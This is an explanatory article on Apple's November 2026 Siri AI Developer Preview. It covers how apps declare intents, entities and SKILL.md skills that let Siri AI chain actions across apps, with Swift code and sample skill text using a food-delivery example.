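# Siri AI Opened to All Apps: Apple's Plan for an Assistant That Acts Through Apps

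## Siri AI and what Apple opened in November 2026

Siri is the assistant that comes with Apple's iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and other devices. A person speaks or types a request, and Siri answers it or carries it out. In 2026 Apple replaced the old software with a rebuilt version, Siri AI, which runs on large AI models. Siri AI can hold a conversation, search a person's messages and photos for answers, and take actions in apps. Apple released it to the public on 14 September 2026 as a beta, a version it still considers unfinished.

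For its first seven weeks, Siri AI could act inside other companies' apps only on common tasks, such as sending a message, for which Apple had written a template. On 3 November 2026, Apple began a test programme, the Siri AI Developer Preview, that removes this restriction. Any developer can now describe an app's own actions to Siri AI, such as ordering a meal, and try asking for them in ordinary language. Apple will not accept apps with these integrations into the App Store until spring 2027, so customers cannot use them yet.

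### From the first Siri to Siri AI

Apple launched Siri in October 2011 with the iPhone 4S. It set alarms, sent text messages and looked up the weather, mostly through Apple's own apps. Other companies' apps had no general way to work with Siri until 2016, when Apple opened it to a short list of task categories that included messaging, internet calls, payments, ride booking, photo search and workouts. A recipe app could not take part because Apple had no category for recipes. Two years later Siri Shortcuts let any app offer an action, though the user had to record a fixed phrase for each one. Everything Apple announced in November 2026 depends on App Intents, a programming framework introduced in 2022 that apps now use to describe their actions and content to the system.

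In June 2024, at its annual developers' conference, WWDC, Apple previewed a new Siri that would draw on what the device held about the user ("personal context"), take account of what was on the screen, and act within and across apps. According to The Keyword, a small technology news site, Apple built much of the iPhone 16's launch marketing around these features. In March 2025 Apple confirmed that they would be delayed while a team under Mike Rockwell rebuilt the underlying software. The Keyword also reports that Apple settled a class action by iPhone 16 buyers for $250 million that December. MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) cites a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Apple's internal versions of iOS 27, the next iPhone operating system, still labeled the new Siri a "beta" in May 2026.

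Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026. Its press release (Apple, 2026) described an assistant that could find the restaurant a friend had recommended in a message, or pull a hotel confirmation number out of an old email. Someone who received a text about a potluck dinner could discuss with Siri AI what to bring and then add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri AI also answers general questions from the web and keeps past conversations in its own app. Its models run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that the company cannot read or keep the data. Apple used Google's Gemini models in the training, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) lists personal context and awareness of the screen as the core upgrades,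 the same two that Apple had previewed for Siri in June 2024.

The September release worked only in English. Apple added more languages on 26 October. 9to5Mac's coverage of Apple's iPhone event the month before had listed French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

Customers can still do fairly little with Siri AI inside apps. On its product page in late November, Apple gave the examples of editing a message just after sending it and adding a song from the car radio to a workout playlist. It named Messages, Music and Reminders, which are all Apple's own apps. Other companies' apps could take part from the start, but only for a narrow range of tasks. In *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers*, written for the marketing news site PPC Land, Rijo (2026) counts 13 areas in Apple's documentation for which templates exist, including audio, calendar, mail and maps. So Siri AI could send a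 WhatsApp message but not book a table through a restaurant app.

### Four terms, with a food-delivery app as the example

An *intent* is one action that an app declares to the system, along with the inputs it needs. For example, "place an order" is an intent whose inputs are a restaurant, some dishes and an address. An *entity* is one kind of content that the app declares, such as a restaurant, a dish or a past order. An *app schema* is Apple's template for a common action or kind of content. Sending the courier a message should fit a schema, but placing the order does not. An *app skill* is the developer's written instructions for combining several actions. With such a skill, Siri AI responds to a request for "the usual Friday dinner" by looking up last Friday's order, checking that the restaurant is open, and asking about any missing dish before it orders.

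With only schemas available to the developer of such an app, Siri AI might message the courier, but it could not do the one thing the app exists for. Many developers had the same problem. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from several developers, including Jordan Morgan, who wrote: "We still had to squeeze our apps into boxes Apple picked."

### The announcement of 3 November

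Rijo reports that Apple published the news on its developer site at 10 a.m. Pacific time, two hours after announcing the 27.3 betas of its six operating systems. In its pitch to app makers, Apple promised businesses new ways to reach their customers. The announcement covers three main changes.

The largest change is that an app can now offer Siri AI "any custom action you've built", in the words of Apple's post, whether or not a schema exists for it. Apple's examples are checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order. Viticci (2026) points out in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* that developers with apps already on sale first have to modernise their existing intents and connect them to Siri.

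App skills are entirely new. In the documentation that Viticci quotes, Apple explains that Siri has information about an app's intents and entities but may need guidance on a complex request. The developer can therefore write a skill that specifies which intent to use for each step, the order of the steps, how to resolve ambiguity and what to avoid. Skills are plain text files with light formatting, so writing one takes more knowledge of how customers use the app than of programming.

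The remaining change lets Siri AI find any entity that an app has put in the device's Spotlight semantic index, a searchable store of app content organised by meaning as well as by keyword. Previously, Siri AI could find only entries that matched one of Apple's schemas. A customer of the delivery app could now ask for "that noodle place from October" and get the right order, provided the developer had added past orders to the index.

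Apple also lets users leave out an app's name when the app is on the screen, is already part of the conversation, or has a Live Activity running (the small status display that shows, say, a courier's progress). Otherwise, they still have to name it. These conditions come from AI Strides' *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to Developers* (2026), a digest that its publisher drafts from other outlets' reports with AI assistance. Tsai quotes a similar example from Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, in which a user says "change the ride address" during a ride and Siri picks the ride-sharing app.

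The preview covers iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS, the system of the Vision Pro headset. It does not cover the Apple TV or the Apple Watch, although Siri AI itself runs in beta on the Watch.

Apple's own apps received the new capabilities first. The company named Mail, Messages, Safari, Calendar, Reminders, Notes, Journal, Photos, Music, Preview, Maps, Weather, Files, Finder and Shortcuts. Rijo puts the total at 15, but Apple wrote "many Apple apps, including" before its list, so the total may be higher. Apple's examples include finding a coffee shop from last week and archiving files that nobody has opened for a year. Viticci found three of Apple's own skills in the first iOS 27.3 beta, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes, so the work had at least started by the day of the announcement.

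The timing surprised people who follow Apple closely, because the company usually saves changes of this size for WWDC, its June conference. Viticci calls this one a "major reversal for a mid-cycle update". The developer Greg Pierce, whom Tsai also quotes, had not expected it before the next WWDC.

### Who can use it, and when

Developers can start building integrations at once, without a separate programme or a new entitlement (a permission that Apple grants an app for certain system functions), according to AI Strides, which relies here on the news site Unite.AI. The integrations work in development-signed builds, which a developer installs directly on test devices, and in builds for internal testers on TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing unfinished apps. Internal testers belong to the developer's own team. External testers, who are invited from outside the company to try an app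 before release, cannot use the preview functions. People with the App Store version of an app cannot use them either, even if the app already contains the code.

A delivery company can therefore have its staff order lunch through Siri AI, but it cannot run an open trial. Until the spring, it will have little evidence of how paying customers phrase their requests or how often Siri AI gets them wrong.

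The first integrations are due to reach customers "within a few months", according to EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026). Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that App Store submissions open in the northern spring of 2027. Customers normally get an app only after Apple has accepted it, so most will probably wait until spring at the earliest. Apple has not given an exact date. At the announcement, it had not published the terms apps must meet either, and it warns in its documentation that App Intents and Siri's behaviour may change during the preview, as Rijo notes. Developers may therefore have to rebuild some of what they make this winter.

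Testers and customers alike need a device that supports Apple Intelligence, which is Apple's name for its AI models and the features built on them. For the four systems in the preview, Apple gave this list in June:

| Product | Models that run Siri AI |
|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and all models from the iPhone 16 on |
| iPad | iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, and iPads with an M1 chip or later |
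| Mac | M1 chip or later |
| Vision Pro | All models |

A few extra features, including more expressive voices and better dictation, need even newer hardware, such as an iPhone 17 Pro or a Mac with an M3 chip and at least 12 gigabytes of memory.

The device must also be set to English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese or Spanish. Radar Digital, a minor outlet, adds that children under 13 cannot use the service. In June Apple ruled out a launch in China until it had dealt with the regulators there. Because of a dispute over EU law, Apple also withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union and barred developers there from testing it on those devices (Apple, 2026). Mac and Vision Pro users in the EU do have access.

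Some Siri AI features depend on powerful models on Apple's servers. In September Apple said that these features would have usage limits, with more generous access for subscribers to most plans of iCloud+, its paid storage service, 9to5Mac reported. The limits apply per day and vary with the complexity of the request and the load on the servers. In early November Apple had published neither a fixed number of requests nor a price for more, according to Radar Digital. The second iOS 27.3 beta, released in mid-November, gave Siri access to Health data and to whole web pages in Safari, and introduced the daily limits with their iCloud+ tiers, according to *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026). If complexity counts against the allowance, the long requests that app skills are meant for will presumably use it up fastest.

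## How an app describes its content and actions to Siri AI

Siri AI acts in an app by calling functions that the developer has declared in advance, rather than by finding and pressing buttons as a person would. It cannot take an action that nobody has declared. Developers write these declarations with the App Intents framework. In its overview of the framework, Apple lists other features that use the same declarations, including Spotlight search, widgets, the iPhone's Action button and the Shortcuts app, in which people assemble their own sequences of actions.

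### An order and a change of address, in code

Take the food-delivery app again, and suppose its developer wants customers to be able to redirect an order that is already on its way. The app needs an entity for the order and an intent for the change. In Swift, Apple's programming language, a simplified version could look like this:

```swift
// The content: one order
struct OrderEntity: IndexedEntity {
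    let id: String
    @Property var restaurant: String
    @Property var address: String
    @Property var status: String
    var courierPhone: String        // not published
}

// This action sends an order to a different address.
// The developer also marks it as a tool for Siri AI.
struct ChangeAddressIntent: AppIntent {
    static let title: LocalizedStringResource = "Change delivery address"

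    @Parameter(title: "Order")            var order: OrderEntity
    @Parameter(title: "New address")      var newAddress: String
    @Parameter(title: "Note for courier") var note: String?

    func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult & ProvidesDialog {
        try await Deliveries.redirect(order.id, to: newAddress, note: note)
        return .result(dialog: "Your order is now going to \(newAddress).")
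    }
}
```

According to Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a session from the June conference, an entity has to convey what the thing is, how the app identifies it and which of its properties matter. It describes records that the app already keeps, without replacing the app's database, and the developer chooses which fields to publish. In *Teaching Siri to talk about your favorite walks in Walk Mate*, Degirmenci (2026) marked the name of each saved walk with `@Property` so that Shortcuts could display it and Siri could say it. Degirmenci left the coordinates of the starting point unmarked, as the courier's phone number is here.

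In the intent, `@Parameter` marks each input, and the question mark after the last one makes it optional. The `perform` function contains the app's code for redirecting an order and returns a result when it finishes. Apple's *App intents* documentation page explains that the result indicates to the system whether the action succeeded and can include text or a small view for Siri to use in the conversation.

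The declaration doesn't list the ways a customer might phrase the request, so Siri AI has to work out which words belong to which input. Plain titles such as "New address" help it do this. Apple's engineers made that point in an online question session on 5 November and added that good titles and descriptions also help Siri AI infer units, according to Gubarenko's (2026) published notes, *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*. When several inputs belong together, as in a flight search, the developer can define a temporary entity that Siri AI fills in on the spot.

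### Finding the right order

Customers don't know an order's identifier, so Siri AI has to match a phrase like "the noodles" to a particular record. Apple's preferred method is the Spotlight semantic index. `IndexedEntity` in the example code makes orders eligible for the index, and a further label on a property, which the example leaves out, makes its text searchable. Apple demonstrates this with UnicornChat, a sample messaging app in which a user can ask for messages about movies and Siri can find ones that mention only film titles. Siri can also answer questions from indexed content, so a customer could ask when the noodles last came and get a date instead of a list.

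In another June session, Apple (2026) told developers to keep the index current by adding new entities as people create them, updating entries when important properties change, and deleting whatever the user has removed. Spotlight may also request that an app reindex its content. Keeping the index current is demanding for a delivery app because an order's status can change every few minutes. An outdated entry could lead Siri AI to describe a cancelled dinner as on its way.

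Some content does not belong in the index because there is too much of it, it sits on a server, or it changes too often. The developer can write a query for it instead. Siri AI passes the user's words to the app, and the app does the searching. Apple acknowledges that this gives the app full control over matching but no search by meaning. In the UnicornChat code, the query only checks whether a contact's name contains the words the user said. CosmoTunes, Apple's sample music app, uses both methods, indexing playlists and looking up songs on request. A delivery company would probably do the same, indexing a customer's past orders and keeping the menus of a whole city on its own servers. A request for "that noodle place from October" would then work well because the past order is in the index, but Siri AI would depend on the company's own search to find a restaurant the customer has never tried.

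### What "this" refers to

People also refer to things on the screen without naming them, as in "cancel this" or "play the third one". Siri AI can read on-screen text without the app's help, but it has access only to what is visible. In Apple's example of a list of songs, Siri can read the titles but cannot act on the tracks, and it may be unable to name the artist if the name is not shown.

Developers can solve this with an annotation, a line of code that links part of the screen to an entity. Apple offers one method for screens that show a single entity, such as the tracking page for tonight's order, and another, the view annotation, for screens that show several, such as a list of past orders. With a view annotation, each row carries the identifier of its order. When the customer says "this one", Siri AI gets that order's record with all its published properties, including any that the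 row does not display. A variant for long lists does not require the developer to label every row, and it keeps track of selected items even after the customer scrolls them out of view.

If Siri takes too long to interpret the entities on the screen, it may ask for clarification or play the wrong song, and Apple notes that people can give up at that point. Apps can therefore supply a short text label for each entity so that Siri does not have to fetch the full record.

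An app can attach the same identifiers to notifications, alarms and whatever is playing. Someone whose AirPods have just read out a message can then say "reply" without naming the recipient.

Developers can also make an entity portable. UnicornChat converts its contacts into a standard format for a person, which other apps can accept without being built to work with UnicornChat. The receiving app determines whether the incoming item matches one it already has or should become a new record. In a shopping example from Apple's documentation, quoted by Viticci, Siri finds the sneakers a user has saved as favourites, looks up the user's partner in Contacts, and sends the partner the details through a messaging app.

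### Schemas and the 13 domains

Most of this system existed when Siri AI came out in September, but an app could use it fully only where its content and actions fitted an app schema. Apple groups the schemas into 13 domains, each covering one area of activity, such as mail or maps.

A schema is an agreed format for an action. When a developer types the schema's name in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, Xcode generates a first version of the code with the inputs Siri needs, as Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework* describes. For "send a message", those inputs include a recipient and the content. The developer connects them to the function that the app's own Send button already uses. Apple handles the harder part, which is recognising the many ways people ask to send a message and asking for the recipient if it is missing.

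Schemas also come in sets, so adopting one can require adopting others. In Apple's demonstration, UnicornChat adopts the schema for sending a message, but the app won't build in Xcode without the schema for drafting one, which Siri needs when the user has to approve the text before it is sent. Xcode can generate a skeleton of the missing code.

Many developers could use this. In the November announcement, which Rijo quotes, Apple credited "thousands of developers" with Siri integrations for directions, to-do lists, messages and audiobooks. An app outside the 13 domains had fewer options. It could adopt a general schema that lets people search inside any app by voice, or offer an App Shortcut, an action that the user triggers with a set phrase containing the app's name. A custom intent without a schema would appear in the Shortcuts app, but Siri AI would not run it when users asked in their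 own words.

Developers ran into this in June. *App Intents + Siri AI*, a thread on Apple's forum, describes an app that matched no schema. Its intent worked in Shortcuts, but Siri answered the same request by saying that it could not do that and that the user should open the app. Another thread, *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, calls the documentation "ambiguous and at times contradictory". The complaint has some basis, because Apple had written that Siri AI works "better" for intents with a known schema, which suggests that it works at least somewhat for the others.

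Jordan Morgan, who makes Elite Hoops, an app for basketball coaches, had the same trouble. The day after the announcement, Morgan (2026) wrote in *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains* that "Domains were never going to work", adding in a footnote that this referred to the whole range of apps, which is too varied for any fixed set of definitions. The forum threads support Morgan's view. A domain serves an activity that thousands of apps share, and Apple has little reason to write one for diagramming basketball plays.

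### Opening Siri AI to any action

Since the 27.3 betas, a developer can mark any intent as a tool. The term comes from AI engineering, where a language model receives a list of described functions, picks one that suits the request, and supplies the inputs. Voorhees (2026), in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, compares this to how coding assistants such as Codex and Claude Code use MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software.

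In Morgan's basketball app, Elite Hoops, a coach can already say "add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", and Siri then asks for the team, name, position and jersey number. Under the new system, Morgan expects a coach to be able to add Maya to the Tigers as a point guard with number 12, then open the team, all in one request. Morgan wrote, "Apple didn't have to invent a basketball domain first!" This was before Morgan had added the new marker to the app, so the comment is an opinion of the design and little evidence of how often it works.

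Existing intents do not become tools automatically, even though many already work with Siri as App Shortcuts. When asked why, according to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers said that matching a set phrase is different from choosing an action from free speech. If Apple exposed every old intent automatically, obvious requests might work while unusual wordings failed. Having to opt in, which the engineers described as a small code change, gives developers a reason to test first.

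In a post that Tsai reproduces, Anders Borum is "extremely happy" with the changes and says that Apple did "the obvious (if hard) thing" by building tools on App Intents. Borum would still like a way to expose an intent only to Siri AI, because although a single intent often works well for both Shortcuts and Siri AI, developers sometimes want a different one for each.

Someone building a shortcut by hand may want small steps with many settings, while a model that has to choose from a list probably works better with a few broad, clearly named actions. At present, an intent written for the model also appears in the Shortcuts app, where people may not know what to do with it. This clutters the app more than it limits Siri AI, and Apple could fix it before the spring.

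### Changing the address by voice

Suppose a customer has ordered noodles to her home but is still at a friend's flat. Her lock screen shows the courier's progress as a Live Activity. She says, "Change the address to 12 Mill Lane, and tell the courier the bell is broken."

Siri AI considers custom actions only from apps that the customer names or that the context points to. She has not named the delivery app, but its Live Activity provides enough context. A search can also make an app's actions available. If she first asks what happened to Tuesday's noodles and Siri AI finds that order in the index, it can use the delivery app's actions for her next request. In a similar example from Morgan, a coach looks up some plays and then has Siri email the notes to a colleague without mentioning Elite Hoops again.

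These conditions leave few candidates, but sometimes more than one. If a user is waiting for both a taxi and a dinner delivery, "change the address" could apply to either app, and Siri AI would have to ask or guess.

Siri AI then fills in the inputs, taking the order from the context and the address and note from the sentence. The engineers say App Shortcuts can't fill several inputs, including free text, from one sentence.

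If she had said only "change the delivery address", Siri AI would have needed to ask for the new one. If two dinners had been on their way, it could have asked her to choose between them, showing the title, subtitle and picture the developer had defined for each order. The app can also ask its own questions while the action is running. Apple's sample app asks for a name when the user starts a second timer, and a delivery app might ask whether to go ahead if delivering to the new address costs more. Apple advises developers to ask such questions sparingly.

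Siri AI then calls the `perform` function, sometimes after asking her to confirm. The action can run without opening the app, in an extension, which is a small separate component that generally starts faster than the full app. When the function returns, Siri AI gives her the result. Developers can write a full sentence for people listening through AirPods and a shorter one to accompany a picture on the screen. They can also supply a custom view, such as a map with the new route.

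Voorhees reports that, starting with iOS 27.3, developers will be able to style these views much as Apple styles its own. Based on past years, Voorhees expects that version in January. The change of address itself would not be possible until spring.

### Why schemas are still worth using

Voorhees writes that Apple's engineers told developers a schema remains their best chance of getting Siri to respond, because Apple has already made sure that schemas work. Developers have to do that work themselves for a custom action, such as a "send" tool that a messaging company writes instead of using the schema. Apple also promises that the June interfaces will "scale with your app as Siri continues to evolve". If that holds, apps that use schemas should benefit from later improvements to how Siri handles common requests, but there is no record yet by which to judge the promise.

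The more tangible advantage of a schema is that Siri AI can use the person's history with that action to choose an app. When someone sends a message from UnicornChat's own screens, the app can report it to the system, which Apple calls donating. The system keeps these reports in a temporary transcript. If the user later asks from the Home Screen to message the same friend, Siri can infer that UnicornChat is the right app. Apps don't need to report actions taken through Siri or Shortcuts, because those actions already go through the system. Apple warns that it may ignore donations from apps that send too many, which should discourage companies from sending extra reports to become the default.

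Apps also use donations to tell Siri about activities in progress. If a driver starts a route by hand in a navigation app and later asks Siri to add a stop, Siri uses the earlier donation to identify which route to change.

According to Gubarenko, the engineers described no setting that would let a user pick a default app for custom actions. Someone who says "order me a pizza" with nothing relevant on the screen or in use will presumably have to name a delivery app, even if they order from the same one often, whereas Siri can choose a messaging app based on the user's habits.

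### Limits on number, time and place

An app can offer Siri AI at most 40 tools. Voorhees and Gubarenko both give this figure, but both were reporting on Apple's developer sessions that week, so they count as a single spoken source. The cap, like the rest of the preview, may still change.

Forty tools are ample for a delivery app, which needs only four to find a restaurant, add a dish, place an order and track it. A professional photo editor with hundreds of commands would have to leave out most of them or combine several into one tool. Apple's engineers recommended staying well within what users need, with each tool doing one meaningful thing, such as adding a product to a cart. They also told developers to test whether the number of tools affects how reliably Siri AI picks the right one.

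Before iOS 27, an intent running in the background had 30 seconds to finish, and *App Intents in iOS 27* gives the example of an action that ran out of time while synchronising a few thousand records. Such an intent can now request more time and report its progress as it runs, the paper explains. It can also handle cancellation partway through, according to *WWDC26 Sessions*, a summary of Apple's conference talks. These changes suit a large upload or export better than a food order, which a restaurant may take five minutes to accept. For an order, the sensible design is probably to finish the intent once the order has been sent and use a Live Activity to show its status while the customer waits. The engineers gave no guarantee about how quickly Siri AI will carry out even a short action.

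Custom actions also need an internet connection during the preview, because Siri AI processes them on Apple's servers. This makes no difference to a delivery app, which needs a connection anyway, but a note-taking app's custom actions won't work offline, even if every note is stored on the phone.

A request on one device also cannot trigger an action on another. A developer whose iPhone app controls a Mac program has to declare the intents in both and build the link between them.

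## How Siri AI handles requests with several steps

A customer can redirect her noodle delivery and leave a note about the doorbell with one action, because the developer gave that intent an optional field for a note. "Order the usual Friday dinner" takes several actions, each depending on the result of the one before.

Apple's devices could already run chains of actions. Morgan could have built a shortcut that added a basketball player and then opened the team, but someone had to pick and connect those steps in advance. In the 27.3 betas, Siri AI assembles the steps when the user asks, and developers can use app skills to influence how it does that.

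### What a skill contains

A skill is a file named `SKILL.md`, written in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. It opens with a few labelled lines that give the skill's name and description, and the instructions follow in ordinary prose. A skill for the Friday dinner could look like this:

```
---
name: repeat-order
description: Reorder a meal the customer has had before, such as "the usual" or "what we had last Friday".
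---
1. Find the past order the customer means. If two orders
   fit, ask which one.
2. Check that the restaurant is open. If it is closed,
   give the opening time and stop.
3. Check that every dish is still on the menu. If one is
   missing, ask before replacing it.
4. State the total and the address, then place the order.
```

Do not spend more than last time without asking.
```

The developer puts the file in a "skills bundle" inside the app, with a folder for each skill. The skill only guides Siri AI in using the intents, which still place the order.

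The sample skill that Morgan wrote for Elite Hoops, the basketball app, has few fixed steps and mostly deals with ambiguity. A coach's comment on a drill, for example, could belong to the reusable drill or to the copy of it in one practice plan, so Morgan instructs Siri AI to distinguish the two. He also instructs it to add to a coach's existing notes unless the coach asks to replace them, and to ask when a recipient is unclear. Skills will probably be most useful for this kind of detail, because a capable model can infer that checking the menu comes before ordering, but not how a particular app stores its drills.

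A language model interprets the instructions and may misread or overlook a line. A delivery company that must never overspend a customer's money should check the spending in the `perform` function, where the check runs every time. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) also recommends ordinary code for tasks that need the same result every time.

A skill can chain up to 32 tool calls, according to Voorhees, citing Apple's developer sessions. The Friday dinner would need perhaps six: one to find the order, one to check the restaurant, one for each of the three dishes, and one to place the order. A request to archive 200 documents would hit the limit if the app's archive action accepted only one document at a time, so developers have a reason to write actions that accept a whole list.

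Voorhees adds that the Xcode 27.3 beta includes a different kind of skill, which Apple wrote for AI coding assistants. These skills help developers add Siri support to an app and test it.

### Why Siri AI sees the description first

Viticci reports that Apple adopted the Agent Skills format. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed the format for its own products and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. A skill is a folder with a `SKILL.md` file. Agent Skills' *Specification* limits a skill's name to 64 characters and its description to 1,024. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Morgan's bundle contains only the `SKILL.md` file, and it is unclear whether Siri AI would run a script if an app included one.

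An assistant that follows the standard loads a skill in stages, which Agent Skills, the project's website, calls "progressive disclosure". At first, the assistant has only the name and description of each available skill. When a request matches a description, it reads the full instructions and carries them out, opening additional files as needed.

This is because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the more text it is given, the less attention each part gets. Morgan's description of the coaching skill is 17 words long, and the instructions are about 130. If a phone had a hundred such skills, the descriptions would total 1,700 words and the instructions about 13,000, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one request. Real skills may be much longer. One of Anthropic's skills, for working with PDF files, keeps its directions for filling in forms in a separate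 document, which Claude opens only when there is a form to fill in.

The drawback is that the model must decide whether to open a skill before seeing its contents. If the delivery company describes its skill as "Helps with orders", Siri AI could open it for a complaint about cold soup and ignore it when someone asks for "the usual". Anthropic advises developers to pay special attention to a skill's name and description for this reason, and to watch how the model uses the skill on real tasks.

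### The agentic planner in the beta code

Apple's documentation covers what developers should write. The best evidence of what happens inside Siri AI comes from Viticci, who examined the code of the first iOS 27.3 beta. What AI engineers call a harness, the software that gives a language model information and carries out the actions it selects, is named the "agentic planner" in the code. Apple has not described the planner publicly and could rename or rebuild it before release.

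Viticci found four new items in it that deal with skills:

| Item in the code | Function |
|---|---|
| `available_skills` | Lists the skills Siri AI can choose from, by name and description, without their full text |
| `view_skill` | Loads the instructions of one skill |
| `activated_skill_instructions` | Holds the loaded instructions for the current turn of the conversation |
| `get_skill_response` | Lets the system receive a skill's result or a follow-up question |

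These closely match the stages of the open format. For the Friday dinner, the planner would presumably begin with `available_skills`, where the description of `repeat-order` mentions "the usual". It would then call `view_skill` to load the text, which would stay in `activated_skill_instructions` while Siri AI worked through the steps and called the delivery app's intents. If the dumplings were off the menu, the question of what to order instead would come back through `get_skill_response`, and Siri AI would ask the customer.

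Viticci says the loaded instructions belong to the current turn. If that is literally true, the planner may have to reload the skill after the customer answers. That would keep old instructions from piling up during a long conversation, but Siri AI would also have to recognise "the spring rolls, then" as part of the same order.

The code shows that Apple has built a way to find, load and follow skills, but not how well it works. In a passage quoted in Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026), Viticci argues that Apple could not have expanded Siri AI this much two months after release without a flexible underlying system for coordinating tools. This is plausible, since adding a tool to a well-built harness takes far less work than writing a new domain, but the timing alone does not prove it.

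### Apple's own skills, and other agents that could read them

Apple's own skill for editing text in Notes, one of three in the first beta, covers a task with several steps. To shorten the second paragraph of a note, Siri AI has to find the note, select the right passage and replace only that passage, which is probably why Apple thought written guidance would help.

Viticci also read Apple's skills for managing files and noticed that they refer to bash commands, the typed instructions programmers use to move, copy and search for files. Apple explains its own tools, which are based on App Intents, by pairing them with equivalent commands. Language models are trained on a huge number of bash commands, so the comparison probably conveys quickly what an unfamiliar tool does. Developers whose actions resemble well-known commands could do the same.

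Because the format is open, other software may also be able to use these files. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer whom Tsai quotes, had wanted a feature like this and wrote that the files would guide Siri "and, clearly, any agent like Claude or Codex".

Troughton-Smith is right that other agents could read the file, since Markdown is plain text and Claude and Codex already use skills of their own in this format. Acting on the file is harder. To use the Friday dinner skill, an agent would need a way to run the delivery app's intents, which the file doesn't provide. The agent would also need access to the app's folder, which is more realistic on a Mac than on an iPhone, where Apple keeps apps out of each other's files.

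Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, calls the standard's specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". One of its fields, for example, is a place for each product to store extra properties of its own. Two assistants could both support the format and still handle the same skill differently. For now, other agents can learn from a skill written for Siri AI, but its developer would have to do further work before those agents could order dinner with it.

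### Sending the sneakers, step by step

Unlike the Friday dinner example, which uses one app, Apple's sneakers example uses several. Someone asks Siri to "send my favorite sneakers to my partner" and names a messaging app.

Apple gives the order of the steps. The inputs, outputs and likely failures in this table follow from the way entities and intents work:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
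|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sneakers | "My favorite sneakers" | The shopping app's record of one pair, with the properties the developer published | The app never indexed favourites, the user saved several pairs, or the entry is out of date |
| Identify the partner | "My partner" | One person's entry in Contacts | No entry has that label, or the label is on the wrong person |
| Hand over the content | The record of the sneakers | Text, a picture or a link that the messaging app accepts | The two apps share no format, or only the product's name gets through |
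| Send the message | The contact, the content and the named app | A sent message, or a draft to approve | The partner doesn't use that app, or the app matches the contact to someone else |

The user never names the shopping app, so Siri AI has to find it through its content. The developer must have added the user's favourites to the Spotlight semantic index, or the app must be showing them on screen. If a shop keeps its favourites only on its own servers, Siri AI would probably fail to find the app at the first step unless the user named it.

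Some of these failures are obvious, such as when the apps share no format and Siri AI can't continue. A wrong answer at an early step is worse because every later step can still succeed. Suppose the user separated from someone last year and never changed the label in Contacts. Siri AI would find a valid contact, the messaging app would accept it, and the picture of running shoes would go to the ex-partner. Each intent would report success. Only a person who checked the recipient before the message was sent would catch the mistake, so it matters a great deal when Siri AI asks for approval, which a later section covers.

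A skill can help with only part of this. The shop's developer can explain what counts as a favourite and which pair to choose if there are several, but can't know which messaging app a customer will name. Morgan's sample skill therefore instructs Siri AI to share content in whatever transferable form is available. The handover then depends on the portable entities that Apple taught developers to build in June, and on the planner connecting two apps whose developers may not know of each other.

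Apple's example describes how Siri AI is meant to behave. The closest thing to a test of it comes from July, before skills existed. In MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci describes asking an early beta to take the latest screenshot from Photos and frame it with a shortcut. Like the sneaker request, this meant finding an item in one place and passing it to an action in another. Siri AI picked the wrong screenshot, then reported that it could not perform the two actions in sequence.

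Other testing that summer went better. In *The New Siri AI*, Benjamin Mayo describes looking at a place in Maps and telling Siri AI to add it to the calendar for the weekend, which it did without further help. This request took fewer steps, since the place was already on the screen and Siri AI only had to add it to the calendar. Both accounts cover Apple's betas from before the planner could read skills, so they provide a baseline for the 27.3 version.

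### How much of an agent Siri AI is

When Apple announced Siri AI in June, Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) noted that rivals had already moved on to agents that write code, use apps and handle tasks at work. A month later, Viticci wrote that the first version "can't be considered an 'agent'". The 27.3 betas weaken that verdict. Software is agentic if it can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal without being told each step, and Apple has now designed Siri AI to do this on request. The coach who wants to add Maya to the Tigers and open the team page doesn't have to name the actions or put them in order.

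The design is still narrow. A fuller agent could also start work without a request, continue while the user does something else, and find another way when a step fails.

There is no sign that Siri AI can start a chain of app actions unasked. Every example in Apple's announcement begins with a person's request, and none of the four planner items that Viticci lists is a timer or a trigger. People can schedule a sequence in the Shortcuts app, but they choose the steps themselves. Siri AI's context is also limited. Morgan points out that it would not have the game plan just because a coach had added a player. In Morgan's example, it has the plays the team is running tonight because the coach has stated them.

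A single action can run in the background, but that doesn't mean a whole plan can continue there. If the customer says "order the noodles when they open at five", something has to keep the request for several hours, check the restaurant, and ask the customer what to do if the noodles are sold out. In June, a developer raised part of this problem on Apple's forum, asking how an action could acknowledge a request at once and return its result minutes later. The extra time and progress reports in iOS 27 help with individual actions. But neither these features nor the skills announced in November give Siri AI a way to set a plan aside and resume it later, so developers should assume for now that it works only while the user is in the conversation.

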